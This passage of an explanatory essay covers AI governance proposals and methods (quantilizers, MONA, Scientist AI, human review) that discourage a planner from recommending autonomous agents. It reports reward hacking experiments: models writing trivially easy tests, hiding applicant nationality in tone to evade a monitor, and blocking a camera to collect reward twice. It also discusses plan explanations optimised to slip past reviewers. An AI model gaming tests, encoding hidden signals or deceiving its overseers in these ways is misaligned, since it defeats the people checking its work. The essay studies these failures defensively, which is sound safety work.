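A later statement from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for global rules by 2026 (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). By mid-2026, the dialogues had partly shifted to other dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a declaration mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

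In the United States, members of Congress put forward several measures in August and September 2026:

| Measure | What it would do | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Have a federal centre track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own | Introduced in the House, August |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set rules | Unveiled 23 September |
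| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Planned, 29 September |

The monitoring bill is the mildest. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, explains that federal evaluators could ask developers how much of their AI research goes ahead without human review. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported the bill on 31 August.

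Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who try to get round its ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would also add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), but *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes its ban as temporary. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a similar British bill as well as American ones.

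China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI has warned that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can anticipate or control. The warning, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), calls for vigilance but does not set out an approval procedure.

An agent capable of running the charity's whole cure programme might match people across enough tasks to fall under the ban on superintelligence. A ban on self-improving AI might not apply, because starting a copy of an existing model does not improve the model. The Beijing rule does cover copies, and read strictly, it would also restrict current products in which a model starts subagents that run the same model. It would not cover a lead agent that starts only weaker helpers.

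But the Beijing rule would do little to stop the charity from building its agent. The planner cannot start the agent, so a staff member has to read the plan, agree to it and type the command, and this counts as explicit human approval and assistance. A stricter rule could require the person who approves an agent to show what it will be able to do and how to stop it. The charity's staff could not do this if they understood the program only from the planner's summary.

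## Planning methods that make such plans less likely

Approval gives little protection when the staff do not understand what they are approving, so it would help if the planner rarely recommended an agent. A ban removes plans that use one from the list of candidates. The charity could also change how the planner picks from the list, what its training rewards, or the question it is given.

### Quantilizers

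The planner in the cure example always takes the plan with the highest score. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), instead leaves part of the choice to chance. It starts from a *baseline*, a trusted probability distribution over plans. For the charity, the baseline might be the plans that human researchers would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution and picks a plan from it at random.

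This puts a limit on harm. Let γ(π) be the probability of plan π under the baseline. If π is in the best fraction, the quantilizer picks it with probability γ(π)/q, and otherwise it never picks it. Its probability of picking any plan is therefore at most γ(π)/q. If h(π) is the harm a plan does, which is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(π)/q) h(π) = (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline.

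With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times the baseline's. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which plans are harmful, or why. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a better expected score.

Suppose the baseline contains a million equally likely plans, one of which builds a dangerous agent. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps 10,000 plans. Even if the dangerous plan is among them, the chance of picking it is 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.000001, it keeps only the top plan, which may be the dangerous one, so no guarantee remains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares q to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the method fails, possibly all at once.

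The limit also applies to good plans. If only ten of the million plans would cure the disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 0.1% chance of picking one of them. If 50,000 would, all 10,000 plans it picks from could be cures. A quantilizer therefore suits a disease that many competent research programmes would eventually cure, but does badly when the cure needs an idea that hardly any researcher would have. A powerful agent would be most useful for diseases of the second kind.

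The guarantee also weakens if the charity chooses one step at a time. Suppose building a dangerous agent takes three steps: renting a server, installing an AI model and giving it the purchasing account. If people in the baseline would take each step 1 time in 100, independently of the others, they would take all three once in a million programmes. A quantilizer that picks whole plans with q = 0.01 keeps the risk to 1 in 10,000. One that picks each step separately with q = 0.01 may take all three every time, because each step could make up the best 1% of the options. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

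Whether a quantilizer avoids such plans depends on its baseline. In MIRI's example, a quantilizer that has to cure cancer is unlikely to do it by making another fatal illness more common, because that plan is very unusual under the baseline. Similarly, it will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if people rarely do so. This is an advantage over the satisficer, which has no reason to prefer an ordinary plan to a strange one.

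Few people had AI agents to delegate to in 2015, but programmers now start them in their ordinary work. Suppose one in ten of the research plans that people write today starts an AI agent. With q at 0.1 or below, such plans could fill the entire best fraction, and the quantilizer would then be certain to recommend a plan that starts an agent. It would still give some protection against dangerous agents. If one in a thousand of those agents is dangerous, the baseline risk is 1 in 10,000, and q = 0.01 allows a risk of up to 1%, which is a hundred times the risk in the earlier example with the same method and the same q.

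The charity could use a baseline of research plans from before AI agents existed, but it would then lose the help of harmless agents too. It would also need a way to build the quantilizer. A simple approximation is to draw a hundred plans from a model that imitates researchers and keep the best, but the model may not imitate them accurately. In a comment on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one of its writers called training a quantilizer an open problem.

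If the quantilizer does pick a plan with an agent in it, that agent may not be cautious. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that choose the way it does.

### Judging steps instead of outcomes

A quantilizer keeps the planner's score and searches less hard for the top of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change the score instead. Their method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

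reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours actions that maximise

reward now + approval now,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

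MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Suppose the charity trains its planner on the results of past programmes. The planner might learn to choose an insensitive safety test in the first month so that its compounds look safe in the second. Ordinary training would reward that choice because the later results looked good, whereas MONA would reward it only according to the scientists' judgement of the test.

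In one of three experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether each test was correct, and the second on how many tests the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a poor program could pass them. With MONA and the same feedback, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

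In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model read everything the first one wrote and penalised any reference to nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without using nationality.

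The last experiment used a small grid world in which a camera ended the game once it detected a box falling into a hole. Systems that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the fully short-sighted MONA system did not.

The method works only if the overseer's approval is independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each loan summary, the hidden references to nationality came back. They also warn that if approval came from a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

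For the charity, MONA would replace S with the scientists' opinion of each step. Suppose the scientists rate a sensible next experiment at 6 out of 10, and a proposal to start an agent that chooses all later experiments at 3. The planner learns to propose the experiment, even if agents have produced more cures. But if the scientists are busy and impressed by AI, they might rate the agent at 8, and the planner would learn to propose agents. Under MONA, the decision depends on the overseer's judgment instead of a calculation of success.

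If an overseer approves of agents, the rest of the method offers little protection. Starting an agent can be a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within one step. They advise developers to keep each step safely below the size that could do unacceptable damage. A command that starts an agent is hard to divide further, because nearly all of its effects come afterwards. The charity could also require approval for each of the agent's own actions, which would bring back many small steps but require much more reviewing.

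MONA also reduces performance. In its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. An experiment that looks pointless to every scientist at the charity would be equally unlikely, even if it would reveal the cause of the disease. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems far more capable than humans, but do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They also note that MONA only removes a training incentive. A model that has picked up long-term aims in some other way may still act on them.

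### Predicting instead of planning

The charity could also ask for probabilities instead of plans. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true. They argue that an AI poses the danger they fear only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, which they call affordances. Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals and restricts the affordances to reporting probabilities.

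The system has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight. Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden agendas would be rare because ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing some goal would cut a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024.

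Bengio has since developed the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes training the system on data that presents measurements and proven results as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said it. The system would then learn that a company called its drug safe without learning that the drug is safe. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that an answer's consequences may not affect the training. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. A system that gained from being proved right might learn to influence events in the same way.

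Suppose this works, and the charity has a predictor with no stake in anything. The charity enters the statement "if we carry out this plan, we will have a cure within ten years" and gets a probability. If it then looks for the best plan by having a program write a million plans and sorting them by predicted probability, it has rebuilt Karnofsky's planner. If the plan with the autonomous AI has a 40% chance of success and the one with the research organisation has 39%, a truthful predictor will output those probabilities, and the plan with the autonomous AI will still rank first.

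Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of instrumental goals could return if people ask the system for action plans, because picking plans with a high probability of success may work much like maximising a reward. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing what it says and entering the results.

A truthful predictor still helps the charity if someone thinks to ask about the agent as well as the cure. The charity could enter the statement "if we carry out this plan, a program will keep running after we order it to stop". If the predictor gave that a 20% probability, the charity would probably reject the plan. Karnofsky hoped his tool would provide this kind of information, and researchers working on Scientist AI are trying to train a system that provides it reliably.

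LawZero would make some of these checks automatic. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how likely the release is to cause any harm on the designers' list, compared with releasing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. For the charity, suppose the staff would start the agent half the time after seeing the 40% figure, and the agent would cause a disaster 2% of the time. Releasing the figure then adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster. If the designers allow an increase of only a tenth of a point, the system withholds the figure, and the research organisation ranks first among the remaining options.

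This protection requires good forecasts of what a new kind of agent would do, which are hard to make for the same reason that an agent is useful. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues for both the predictor's accuracy and the safety of its answers, and both arguments depend on the predictor being honest.

The charity could avoid the ranking by asking only for the next experiment. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system keeps several theories of the disease and suggests experiments likely to distinguish between them. An experiment will settle the question between two equally likely theories if they predict opposite results, but it is worthless if they predict the same result. People run the experiment, add the result to the data and repeat the process. The system has much less reason to suggest an agent when asked for an informative experiment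 than when asked for the best route to a cure. People carry out the research with very good advice from the system, and they can adapt to surprises.

The system is slower because people have to do everything except the thinking. It is also unclear whether anyone can build it at full scale. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so sound in practice. They also worry that it will arrive too late to matter because leading models advance so fast and are so expensive to match.

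According to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection until recently was that people want agents. Bengio now believes developers can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, the charity might get an agent it could trust more than most, but it would still have to decide whether to start one.

### People who read the plan

All these methods leave the final decision to a person, as Karnofsky's original proposal did. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky gives an example of how hard that decision can be. The chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing. The full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which is completely open to inspection but too large for anyone to read.

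An obvious remedy is to require plans that people can understand, though if the planner optimises its explanations, the result depends on what it optimises them for. Rewarding predictions that come true can produce self-fulfilling ones, as in the story of the patient who is told that death is certain and dies as a result. If the planner optimises its explanations only for a good result, Yudkowsky points out, it may tell people something false that leads them to bring the result about. If it optimises explanations for people's happiness, it may persuade them to take drugs.

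Explanations optimised for approval are much worse than unhelpful ones. Suppose a plan contains a dangerous agent, and any one description of the plan has a 10% chance of hiding this from the reviewers. If the planner writes one description, the reviewers have a 90% chance of catching the agent. If it writes 20 independent descriptions and shows the reviewers the one they are most likely to approve, the chance that they see one that hides the agent rises to 88%, because only one of the 20 needs to hide it.

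Karnofsky hoped to avoid this by having a fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, print the plan and answer questions. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could give useful answers, because they have to leave out nearly all of a plan's effects. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program may not mention the loss if it has no information that people value music, and it would never finish if it tried to list every effect. A report on the charity's agent could similarly describe its experiments at length and omit that it can open bank accounts.

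Karnofsky replied that software developers had solved such problems many times. His example was Google Maps, whose users understand the route on the screen even though nobody could follow the raw calculations. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict what Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and any one of its recommendations was hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good tools for understanding it. Neither of them had evidence about plans as complicated as a cure.

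The 2025 experiments on MONA provide some evidence of what step-by-step checking can miss, although the checkers were language models, not people. In the loan experiment, the monitor read every word and found almost nothing to penalise, even though the outcome depended on the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing only the nationality and comparing the results. In the programming experiment, the checker correctly judged each test to be correct but missed a fault in the set as a whole. Human reviewers who read a plan one step at a time could make the same mistake. They would probably learn more by changing a detail of the request and comparing the new plan with the old, or by running the agent's program on an isolated computer.

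Reviewers do best when they can leave most of the verification to a checker they trust, as mathematicians can with Lean. Research plans have no such checker, and reviewers may get their main evidence about a plan's steps from the planner itself.

Reviewing a plan takes little time if it has ten decisions spread over several years. But if the charity wanted people to approve everything its agent did, and the agent took 200 actions a day, reviewing each for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours a day. The reviewers would soon be tempted to approve actions in batches, or to let the agent decide which ones to show them.

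### Combining the methods

These methods act on different parts of the argument about planners, so the charity could use them together. The fourth premise requires a strong search, and a quantilizer weakens it. MONA replaces the score in the first premise with human judgement, and an impact penalty would change that score. Scientist AI answers a narrower question than "what is the best plan?" The fifth premise requires someone to carry out the plan, and human review can prevent that. The charity might draw a hundred plans from a human baseline, have scientists judge the steps, use a predictor to assess the dangers of the few best plans, and have its staff read the one selected.

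However, these checks would not fail independently. If researchers come to regard AI agents as ordinary laboratory equipment, agents will be common in the baseline, scientists will approve of them, and staff will see nothing odd in a plan that starts one. Only the predictor's estimate of harm need not follow professional opinion, which is a good reason to use it even if it is less accurate than its designers hope.

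The methods limit the agent once it is running only if the charity also applies them to the agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their predictor to estimate the harm from each action an agent proposes, and blocking any action whose estimated harm is above a threshold. They add that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it. The charity would therefore need a trustworthy predictor that capable before it started the agent.
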